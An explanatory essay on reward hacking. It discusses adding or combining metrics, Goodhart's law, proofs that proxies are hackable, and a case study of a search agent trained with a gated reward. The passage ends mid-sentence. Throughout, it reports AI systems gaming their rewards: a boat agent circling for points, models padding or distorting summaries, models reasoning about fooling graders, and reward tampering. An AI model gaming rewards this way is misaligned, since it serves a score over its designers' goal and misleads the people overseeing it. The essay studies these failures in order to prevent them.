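# Adding metrics to close reward loopholes, and the case for conflicting metrics with human sampling

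## What is a reward loophole, and why do designers respond by adding a metric?

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the best-known method of this kind, a program tries out behaviours, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that brought more. Designers choose the reward to stand in for something they want, such as a won race or a helpful answer. A reward loophole is a way to increase the reward that doesn't serve what the designers wanted, or that harms it. An AI system that uses such a loophole is reward hacking. Some researchers prefer the term specification gaming, including Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected around 60 cases when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020).

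The true goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A metric, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples from machine learning: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code. An optimiser is any process that searches for higher scores, such as reinforcement learning or an agent that keeps revising its own work until a test passes. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely the optimiser searches.

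In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the standard early case, an agent that the company had trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

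A case from 2026 was harder to spot because no evaluation score dropped. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers, and later models mentioned such creatures even more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward signal, designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this signal tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers where the reward had never applied, partly because model outputs were reused as training data. Nobody counted the creatures until users had complained about an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher had mentioned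 them.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of the training data. Designers can remove a faulty metric when it serves a feature they can do without. Usually it serves the system's main purpose, so they keep it and add another metric.

### The usual repair

A 2017 robot experiment shows why adding a metric is a natural response to a loophole. The researchers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to state, and together they rule out the flip. The designers can see the failure, name what the metric missed, and check afterwards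 that the failure has gone.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) makes a more general argument for adding metrics, using a school as an example. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of the measured results, art, science and physical education count for nothing, and the school has an incentive to cut them. Even a rough measure of the missing subjects reduces that incentive.

A metric can miss many things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase because it stands in the robot's way. The designers can penalise broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and listing every such harm may not be feasible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical proof that proxies that can never mislead are very rare.

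### A system that writes summaries

Suppose a company builds a system that summarises long reports. The true goal is to give a busy reader a correct picture of the report. Nobody can compute that, so the designers list each report's key points and score the summary on the share of them it mentions (the coverage score). The summaries soon grow longer, because an extra sentence may pick up another key point and never lowers the score. Real systems behave in much the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its examples of reward hacking a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output.

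The designers respond with a brevity score. Suppose the report has ten key points, and the new reward is one point for each key point covered, minus one point for every hundred words. Any formula that turns several metrics into one reward is a combination rule, and this one is a weighted sum. Here are three summaries the system might produce:

| Summary | Key points covered | Words | False statements | Reward for coverage alone | Reward for coverage and brevity |
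|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 150 | 0 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Padded | 10 | 900 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Compressed | 10 | 120 | 3 | 10 | 8.8 |

Under coverage alone, the padded summary ties for first place, and padding is the easier way to get there. Adding the brevity score moves it to last place, well below the careful summary, as the designers intended. The repair would succeed if the optimiser never found the compressed summary, but a wider search does find it. According to the report being summarised, a drug eased symptoms in one of two trials, and only in patients under forty. The compressed summary reduces this to "the drug eases symptoms", which is false but still covers the key point and saves words.

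Accuracy was always part of the true goal, but neither metric measures it. An aspect of the true goal that no metric measures is a blind spot. This one did little damage at first, because a system with unlimited room can copy the report's qualifications in full. The brevity score penalised keeping those qualifications, so the second metric left the blind spot in place and rewarded the optimiser for exploiting it. The designers can add a third metric for accuracy, but they will then have to ask what a short, complete summary with no false sentences can still get wrong. It might, for instance, give a footnote the same weight as the main finding.

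### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The summaries are an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that several central banks tried in the early 1970s to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship to it, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Amodei and colleagues apply the point to a cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses may ordinarily be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

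*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a metric and its goal, and several often act at once. Adding a metric helps much more against some of them than against others.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the true goal plus a random error, M = G + ε, then whatever scores highest probably has an error in its favor as well as real merit, and will be worse than its score. A coverage scorer that occasionally credits a key point by mistake will have made more of those mistakes on the winning summary than on the average one. Averaging k metrics with independent errors of equal size makes the error variance k times smaller, but not zero, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

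Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Wider coverage may well go with a better summary when summaries are one page long, but probably not when they are ten pages long. An extra metric helps most with this kind of failure because designers can penalise departures from the familiar range, but they have to know in which direction the system will depart. The brevity score, for example, guarded against length but not distortion.

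In causal Goodhart, someone changes a metric through actions that don't affect the goal. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts grading students on how many questions they ask. Students may then ask more questions without necessarily learning more. Similarly, a summary could end with a bare list of the report's headings, which would count as covering key points without informing the reader. An extra metric helps here only if the same trick doesn't raise it too.

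In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims responds to the metric. The usual example, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Extra metrics make this kind of gaming more work, but the agent can study the new metric as it studied the old one. Manheim observes that evaluators must also work out how people could game each measure they add.

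The extremal mechanism describes a system well enough if it drifts into padding because padding scored well, since such a system needs no aims of its own. Newer systems fit that description less well. Rogero surveys cases from 2026 in which models reasoned explicitly about how to fool the grader, which is closer to the adversarial mechanism, where an added metric gives the least protection. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, from 2018, distinguishes reward gaming, in which the reward wrongly favours a bad behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Extra metrics may not prevent this second kind of reward hacking at all, because an agent that can rewrite one score on a computer can probably rewrite two.

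### The proposal and where its parts come from

One proposal for improving on repeated patches has two parts. Designers first choose conflicting metrics, so that the easy way to raise one lowers another. Coverage and brevity already conflict in this way, since padding raises coverage and lowers brevity. People then judge a random sample of the outputs against the true goal. This human sampling, or spot-checking, is meant to catch problems the metrics miss. For example, a person who compares a compressed summary with its report has a good chance of noticing that the drug worked in only one of the trials.

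The parts of this combination come from AI safety, management and the study of measurement, not from a single founding text. The writers who contributed them had different problems in mind.

In AI safety, the idea of adding metrics comes from a short passage on "multiple rewards" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of ten preliminary approaches to reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues list. They suggest that several rewards together may be harder to hack than one. The rewards could be different proxies for the same informal objective or separate physical implementations of the same formula, and designers could combine them by taking the average, the minimum or a quantile. Amodei and colleagues also warn that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. If the summary system had three different coverage scorers, for example, padding would raise all three scores.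 They propose using several metrics but do not say that the metrics should conflict.

That idea is older and comes from manufacturing. In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove, an executive at the chip maker Intel, advises managers to pair indicators so that they measure both an effect and its counter-effect, such as inventory levels and shortages. Manheim applies a similar idea to metrics in general, under the heading of diversification. He argues that additional measures can improve a system even when each is less closely correlated with the goal than the original. He also observes that metrics which call for different behaviours are to some extent in tension, which makes gaming harder. He warns that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat on tests, a caution similar to the one in *Concrete Problems*.

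Detailed human evaluation is often too expensive to apply to every training example, so Amodei and colleagues also propose using a cheap proxy frequently and the true evaluation occasionally. In one version, the agent receives the true reward on a random subset of episodes. Their scheme uses the human verdicts to train the agent, but designers can also use such verdicts as a held-out measure, which helps them judge the system but is never used to train or select it. In its account of the boat race, OpenAI guessed that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but it did not report testing this.

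Grove also recommends sampling. When he wrote his book, the American embassy in London was checking every one of about a million visa applications a year and approving about 98 percent of them. He thought thoroughly checking a sample would clear the queues at little extra risk, much as tax audits keep most taxpayers honest without an inspector reading every return. Some of his paired metrics include a human check. He pairs the number of vouchers an accounts department processes with the errors that auditors or suppliers find, and the floor area that cleaners cover with a senior manager's rating of the work. But he treats pairing and sampling as separate techniques, using pairing to keep managers from overreacting to a single number and sampling to make inspection cheaper.

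Thomas and Uminsky come closest to combining the two parts. They recommend using a slate of metrics alongside qualitative accounts, such as employees' first-hand experience of a company, though these accounts are not a random sample. They also want the people a system affects to help design its metrics. Although the paper is about AI's reliance on optimising metrics, its examples of a slate come from organisations where people read the metrics and make the decisions, such as a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing the slate to a single score. A manager can follow that advice, but the designers of the summary system cannot follow it in full, because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single number to optimise.

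## Why does each added metric narrow the gap without closing it?

After the designers of the summary system add a brevity score, the optimiser still maximises a single number. If they give the metrics M₁ to Mₖ the weights w₁ to wₖ, the reward is R = w₁M₁ + … + wₖMₖ. A system's average reward is the same weighted sum of its average scores on the separate metrics. Mathematically, a weighted sum of twenty metrics is one proxy, and any theorem about a single imperfect proxy applies to it.

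The sum also hides differences between outputs. Under the summary reward, seven key points in 150 words and eight key points in 250 words both earn 5.5, although a reader may well prefer one to the other. Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an agent which receives only one score can optimise in only one direction, where that score rises fastest. Designers cannot use the score to control changes that leave it unchanged.

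### When can a higher score never mean a worse result?

The proof by Skalse and colleagues that safe proxies are very rare starts from a strict definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value J is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

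A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value. The definition allows ties, so the proxy may give the same score to two policies that differ in true value.

Two kinds of proxy pass the test easily. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but an optimiser learns nothing from it. An equivalent reward, such as the true reward multiplied by two, ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Designers would like a proxy in between that is simpler than the true goal but still informative and safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that nothing in between exists if the available policies include an open set, which roughly means a region of policies where every action's probability can go slightly up or down.

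A policy's visit count F(s, a) is how often, on average, it takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's value under a reward R is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all situations and actions, so it is linear in the visit counts. Each policy is then a point in space, and each reward is a direction in which value rises. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies has room for that step. Two rewards avoid this only if they point the same way among the changes that policies can actually bring about. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without assuming linearity, by comparing the gradients of the two values at each policy.

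The theorem still holds if designers exclude bad policies and consider only those that come within a small margin of the best. It also holds if they consider only policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation, because both sets contain an open region.

Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot can only clean or not clean each room, it has eight policies. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy rewarding the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable over these policies. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Roughly, an omission is safe when the total value of everything left out is no greater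 than the value of any single thing included.

The omission that was safe with eight policies becomes unsafe once the robot can mix them by varying its routine from day to day. If it cleans the attic every day and nothing else, it earns 1 from the two-room proxy and 1 in true value. If it cleans the attic every second day and the kitchen every day, it earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. The proxy therefore gives the worse policy a higher reward.

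Skalse and colleagues prove that an informative, unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies, including all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. The proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it towards a reward that reverses one of its rankings. Just before the ranking reverses, the two policies tie, and the reward at that point is the unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal, so it can't make some policies tie while ranking others apart.

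*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the smallest case of this exception, guaranteeing that the repaired reward is not hackable over just two policies, the one optimal for that reward and a reference policy. In general the exception offers designers little help, because its proof builds the safe proxy from the true reward, which designers can't write down. A language model's possible policies are also closer to an open region than to a short list, because training adjusts its word probabilities by small amounts.

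A weighted sum of metrics therefore remains hackable until it ranks policies exactly as the true goal does. Adding a metric may greatly reduce the number or severity of wrong rankings, but a yes-or-no definition of hackability doesn't measure that progress. Skalse and colleagues suggest graded definitions for future work, which would count only reversals that reduce true reward by more than ε, or estimate how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order.

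A small error in the reward can still do a lot of damage. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The faulty proxy also gives a small reward for a stage on the way. Staying at that stage earns more proxy reward on average than going on to the goal, so an agent that maximizes the proxy never finishes the task.

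### What happens to the attributes nobody measures?

An optimiser may not find a harmful improvement even when one exists. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies where an optimiser ends up when its proxy leaves out part of the goal. It describes the state of the world by L attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and once they run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers reward only some of the attributes, and the optimiser changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

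If this process settles, every unrewarded attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on a rewarded one, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. To put numbers on this, suppose it starts with 3 units each of revenue and quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The best possible state has 5 units of each, a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of the rewarded attributes,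 full optimisation ends as follows:

| Rewarded attributes | Final revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Total value | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 | −8.0 |
| Revenue, quality | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | −3.9 |
| Revenue, quality, diversity | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 | −0.7 |
| All four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 | +2.0 |

Each added metric brings the outcome closer to the best one, but even with three of the four attributes in the reward, full optimisation leaves things slightly worse than at the start. The decline may not be visible early on, because a system rewarded for revenue and quality can pass through the best state, with 5 units of everything, and then keep sacrificing diversity and well-being. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version of the example, true value eventually drops below its starting level for every pair of rewarded attributes.

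Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unrewarded attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds because each additional unit of an attribute adds less for the resources it uses. The optimiser keeps trading away unrewarded attributes for rewarded ones long after the losses exceed the gains. This happens with any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, whichever search method drives the proxy to its maximum.

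In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these conditions are a poor fit. They exclude any true goal with a worst possible value, although optimising a proxy can clearly harm such goals too. They also guarantee a loss only when some floor is low enough. If the recommender had started with 2 units each of revenue and quality, for a total of 16, rewarding three attributes would have raised the total to 17.3.

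Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unrewarded attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Full optimisation must then end in a loss. The recommender that starts at 18 meets this condition whichever attribute the designers leave out, since no state with one of the four at zero is worth more than 17.3. The condition is plausible for a system or institution that already works fairly well, but much less so for an untrained system, whose summaries can hardly get worse.

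A system may not abandon the unmeasured attributes completely. Wang and Huang adapt a model from economics in which the agent partly follows the true goal and partly follows the evaluation. It divides limited effort among N dimensions of quality, only K of which the evaluation covers. The degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour is λ, between 0 and 1. If w is how much a dimension matters to the designers and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent gives a measured dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w.

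Suppose the designers value coverage, brevity and accuracy equally, the metrics give coverage and brevity those same weights but do not measure accuracy, λ is one half, and quality grows with the square root of effort. Ideally, the agent would spend a third of its effort on each, but it spends 44 percent each on coverage and brevity and 11 percent on accuracy. Adding a correctly weighted accuracy metric would restore the even split. Wang and Huang accept that their result fails once the evaluation covers every dimension, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for AI in general.

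Wang and Huang also argue that full coverage is harder to reach when agents have many tools. Designers must check both each tool and whether the agent properly uses one tool's output as input to another. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If a fixed share of these pairs adds a new dimension of quality, and the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of quality that is measured tends towards zero as tools are added. This result depends on how many pairs interact, which Wang and Huang assume rather than measure.

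Designers can also change the metrics as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value rises over small steps if the designers always reward the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources and the optimiser wastes nothing. If the optimiser also leaves every unrewarded attribute unchanged, and the designers keep switching to the attributes that currently matter most and least, the process reaches the best state. Neth objects that designers would need to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy.

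### When does a set of metrics close a loophole?

For small changes, an exact test can show whether a set of metrics leaves a loophole open. Suppose the designers of the summary system consider one small change at a time and accept it only if no metric falls. Each change can affect the summary's length, its selection of key points, and its truthfulness. The change (2, −1, 0) makes the summary two units longer and its selection one unit worse, and leaves its truthfulness unchanged.

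A gradient lists how much a quantity rises for each extra unit of each feature. Take the true goal to be (0, 1, 1), so that selection and truth matter equally and length has no value in itself. Coverage is (1, 1, 0), because both a longer summary and a better selection mention more key points, and brevity is (−1, 0, 0). To find the effect of a change, multiply it by the gradient feature by feature and add up the results:

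| Change in length, selection, truth | Effect on coverage | Effect on brevity | Effect on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| (0, 1, −3) | +1 | 0 | −2 |

The padding in the top row passes if coverage is the only metric, but fails once brevity is also measured. The change in the bottom row fits more key points into the same length by distorting them. It passes both metrics and harms the goal more than the padding did.

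Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, determines when such a change exists. Write g for the gradient of the goal and m₁ to mₖ for the gradients of the metrics. Exactly one of two things is true. Either some change harms the goal without lowering any metric, or

g = λ₁m₁ + … + λₖmₖ, with every λ zero or greater.

The combinations on the right form a cone. *Formalization of Optimality Conditions for Smooth Constrained Optimization Problems* (2025) includes a computer-checked proof of the lemma that works with cones of this kind. For one half of the lemma, if g is such a combination, the effect of a change on the goal is the same combination of its effects on the metrics, so a change that lowers no metric can't harm the goal. For the other half, if g lies outside the cone, a plane through the origin separates g from the cone. A step perpendicular to that plane, towards the cone's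 side, lowers no metric but harms the goal.

No combination of coverage and brevity equals (0, 1, 1), because both metrics have a zero for truth. If truth were not at stake, perhaps because the system could only copy whole passages from the report, the goal would be (0, 1, 0), which is exactly coverage plus brevity. Any change that lowered neither metric would then leave the selection at least as good as before, so the two metrics would close the gap. Coverage alone would still allow padding. Brevity has no value of its own under this goal, but it cancels coverage's bias towards length.

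When truth also matters, the two metrics still remove most of the harmful changes. If every direction of change is equally likely, half of all directions harm the goal, one in six harms it and passes the coverage test, and only one in 48 harms it and passes both tests. A harmful change passes both only if it does not lengthen the summary, improves the selection by at least as much as it cuts the length, and reduces truth by more than it improves the selection. Among the changes the designers accept, the harmful share falls from a third with coverage alone to a sixth with both metrics. Random changes would seldom take one of the remaining harmful directions, but an optimiser may move directly towards them if accuracy uses up words that could cover more key points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has this kind of trade-off.

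A perfect truth metric, (0, 0, 1), would close the gap, because the coverage, brevity and truth metrics add up to the goal. A real fact-checking score will probably respond to other things as well. Suppose it also rises when a summary uses cautious phrases such as "may" and "reportedly", which have no value in themselves. Cautious phrasing is then a fourth feature, so the goal becomes (0, 1, 1, 0) and the fact-checking metric is (0, 0, 1, 1). The change (0, 0, −1, 1), which swaps some truth for cautious wording, leaves all three metrics unchanged but harms the goal. Designers can close the gap again by adding a penalty for cautious phrases, if the penalty responds to nothing else. Adding a metric can therefore work, but each new one may introduce a feature that another metric has to cancel.

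If the designers have a single reward, the cone contains only multiples of that reward's gradient, so the goal's gradient must point in exactly the same direction. This condition underlies *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, and a weighted sum of metrics meets it only with the right weights.

The test applies to one point at a time, and the gradients of the goal and the metrics may shift as the system changes. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a version for whole rankings. Under standard assumptions about utility, if a group's judgement always respects its members' unanimous preferences, it must be a weighted sum of their utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a judgement that nearly respects those preferences must be close to such a sum. For metrics, this means that if changes that pass every metric almost never harm the goal, the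 goal is already close to some weighted sum of those metrics. Designers therefore have to measure nearly everything the goal contains to close the gap almost completely.

### How likely is the harm?

None of these theorems shows how often harm occurs. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their definition also counts disagreements that are unlikely to matter in practice, such as an agent that is learning to wash dishes finding a solution to climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true one. In 2022 they judged that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care, though they also cited experiments by Pan and colleagues in which it occurred in five of nine settings with hand-made proxies. That judgement predates the 2026 cases that Rogero surveyed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result concerns the end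 of a long optimisation and doesn't show how soon the decline begins.

Probability theory gives a better idea of how bad the typical result will be. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, start from the formula for regressional Goodhart, M = G + ε, but allow the error to depend on the goal. They represent optimisation pressure by looking only at outcomes whose score is above a threshold, and then raising the threshold. They distinguish four results:

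| Form | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The metric stays correlated with the goal, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

Which form occurs depends largely on how common extreme values are. They are very rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but turn up regularly, though still uncommonly, in a heavy-tailed one. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign form, even if the two are correlated. If the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, outcomes that score above a high threshold m have an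 expected true value of about 0.8m. The score overstates the true value, but selecting for higher scores still raises the true value.

The outlook is worse when the goal is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a large error than from real merit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes weak Goodhart, where further optimisation becomes useless, from strong Goodhart, where it becomes harmful. Earlier work had found the weak form when goal and error are independent, but Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and get the strong form. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. However, the decline in their example is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the link between error and goal can matter as much as the tail. The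 compressed summaries have this damaging kind of link, because they gain coverage by giving up truth.

In the benign case, each added metric raises the expected true value by a predictable amount but never brings it all the way to m. In the bell-curve example, averaging two metrics with independent errors of the same size raises it from 0.8m to 0.89m, and averaging three raises it to 0.92m. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several metrics could make a proxy more robust in general, but they leave open how to combine them.

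## Does it matter how the metrics are combined?

In the summary system, adding coverage to brevity discourages padding only because the two metrics have equal weight. Suppose the designers decide that coverage matters more and count it twice. A change of (3, −1, 0) in length, selection and truth raises coverage by 2 and lowers brevity by 3. The equally weighted sum and the true goal both fall by 1, but the new sum, 2 × coverage + brevity, rises by 1. The new weights therefore reward padding again, even though neither metric has changed.

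A weighted sum sets a rate of exchange. The optimiser can give up any amount of one metric if it gains enough on another. Other combination rules restrict these exchanges:

| Rule | Reward | What the optimiser can give up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁M₁ + … + wₖMₖ | Any metric, for enough of another | A wrong weight makes a shortcut profitable |
| Minimum | The lowest of M₁, …, Mₖ | Any score above the lowest | One faulty or badly scaled metric controls the reward |
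| Gate | M₁ + g(M₁) × (the other metrics), where g is near 0 when M₁ is low | The other metrics, as long as M₁ is low | The other metrics have no effect if M₁ never rises, and a loophole in M₁ opens the gate |
| Constraint | M₁, provided that M₂ ≥ θ₂, …, Mₖ ≥ θₖ | Anything above the thresholds θ | A threshold is too low to protect anything, or so high that it forces the optimiser into a loophole |

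To compare the rules on the three summaries from the first section, we define coverage as the share of the ten key points a summary includes, and brevity as 1 minus the word count divided by 1,000. The gate here is coverage + coverage × brevity, and the constraint is a limit of 200 words.

| Summary | Coverage | Brevity | Equal sum | Minimum | Gate | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
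| Padded | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | Not allowed |
| Compressed | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 1.00 |

All four rules rank the compressed summary first, despite its three false statements, and the padded one last. The compressed summary beats the careful one on both metrics, so any rule that gives a higher reward for higher scores must rank it above the careful one.

The rules do differ in which flaws they fail to penalize. Under the minimum, the careful summary could grow from 150 to 300 words without lowering its combined score, because coverage would still be the lower of its two scores. The constraint lets it grow to 200. Under the equal sum, an empty summary earns 1.0 for perfect brevity, almost as much as the padded one, whereas the other three rules give it zero.

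### A search agent that behaved better and answered worse

A sum can therefore pay for secondary qualities when the main job isn't done. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a project in which this seems to have happened. Verma was training a language model with four billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. A reward for correct answers alone could not distinguish an agent that looked things up from one that guessed from memory, so Verma added four components:

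R = f1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's. Grounding rewards answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The three penalties apply to the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed tool calls.

At step 500 of training, an average of 26.8 percent of the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding was about 88 percent, but exact matches had dropped to 19.9 percent. The agent was making only about one query per question, which keeps the cost and redundancy penalties low. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed into outputs that hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

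Verma concludes that the fault lay in the form of the reward and not in its weights, because every component of a sum pays out whether or not the answer is right. The repair was a gate:

R = f1 + f1·σ(f1)·aux

Here aux is the weighted total of the other four components, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The multiplier f1·σ(f1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose good behaviour is worth 0.4:

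| F1 of the answer | Reward under the sum | Reward under the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

When the metrics are summed, the agent can earn 0.4 on a question it gets entirely wrong. The gate reduces that reward to zero, so improving the agent's other behaviour on that question doesn't raise its score. Verma chose a smooth multiplier over a strict 0 or 1 so that an almost correct answer would still earn something for good behaviour.

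Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but the gate has weaknesses. It switches off the penalties along with the rewards, so a wrong answer after twenty searches earns the same zero as a wrong answer after one. It also depends entirely on F1. If the reference answer is "George W. Bush" and the agent replies "George H. W. Bush", it has named the wrong president but still gets an F1 of 0.86 and a multiplier of 0.60. And if a task is so hard that F1 is close to zero on nearly every attempt, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the other components. Verma suggests giving partial credit or first training the model on worked examples.

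Verma removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the gate, the agent got worse but did not collapse. A gate fixed at a constant value, which is mathematically another weighted sum, did worst. The ungated sum had collapsed in the original run, so this result suggests that other improvements to the training method also helped prevent collapse. One of them, Clip-Cov, controls the model's exploration, and the agent's progress became erratic without it.

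The same tests also supported using more metrics. When Verma removed all four added components and rewarded F1 alone, the agent searched more and more without answering better, and the run collapsed by about step 600. The versions with several components kept training. Verma's explanation is that once F1 stops improving on the questions within the agent's reach, rewarding F1 alone gives the agent nothing more to learn from, while rewarding grounding or efficiency may still help it learn. This works only if the components measure different things, since components that all track correctness would stop improving at the same time.

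These results come from one project with one small model. Verma meant to test each component separately, but the run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started. The final accuracy is also uncertain, because two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent. That gap is unexplained, and it is slightly larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent that prompted the redesign.

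### Several estimates of the same thing

Verma's five components measured different qualities. Designers can also collect several estimates of one quality, such as how much people would like an answer. A reward-model ensemble does this with several reward models and a rule for combining their scores, much as Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016.

Ensembles are a response to a problem that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured for single reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score, using either reinforcement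 learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest.

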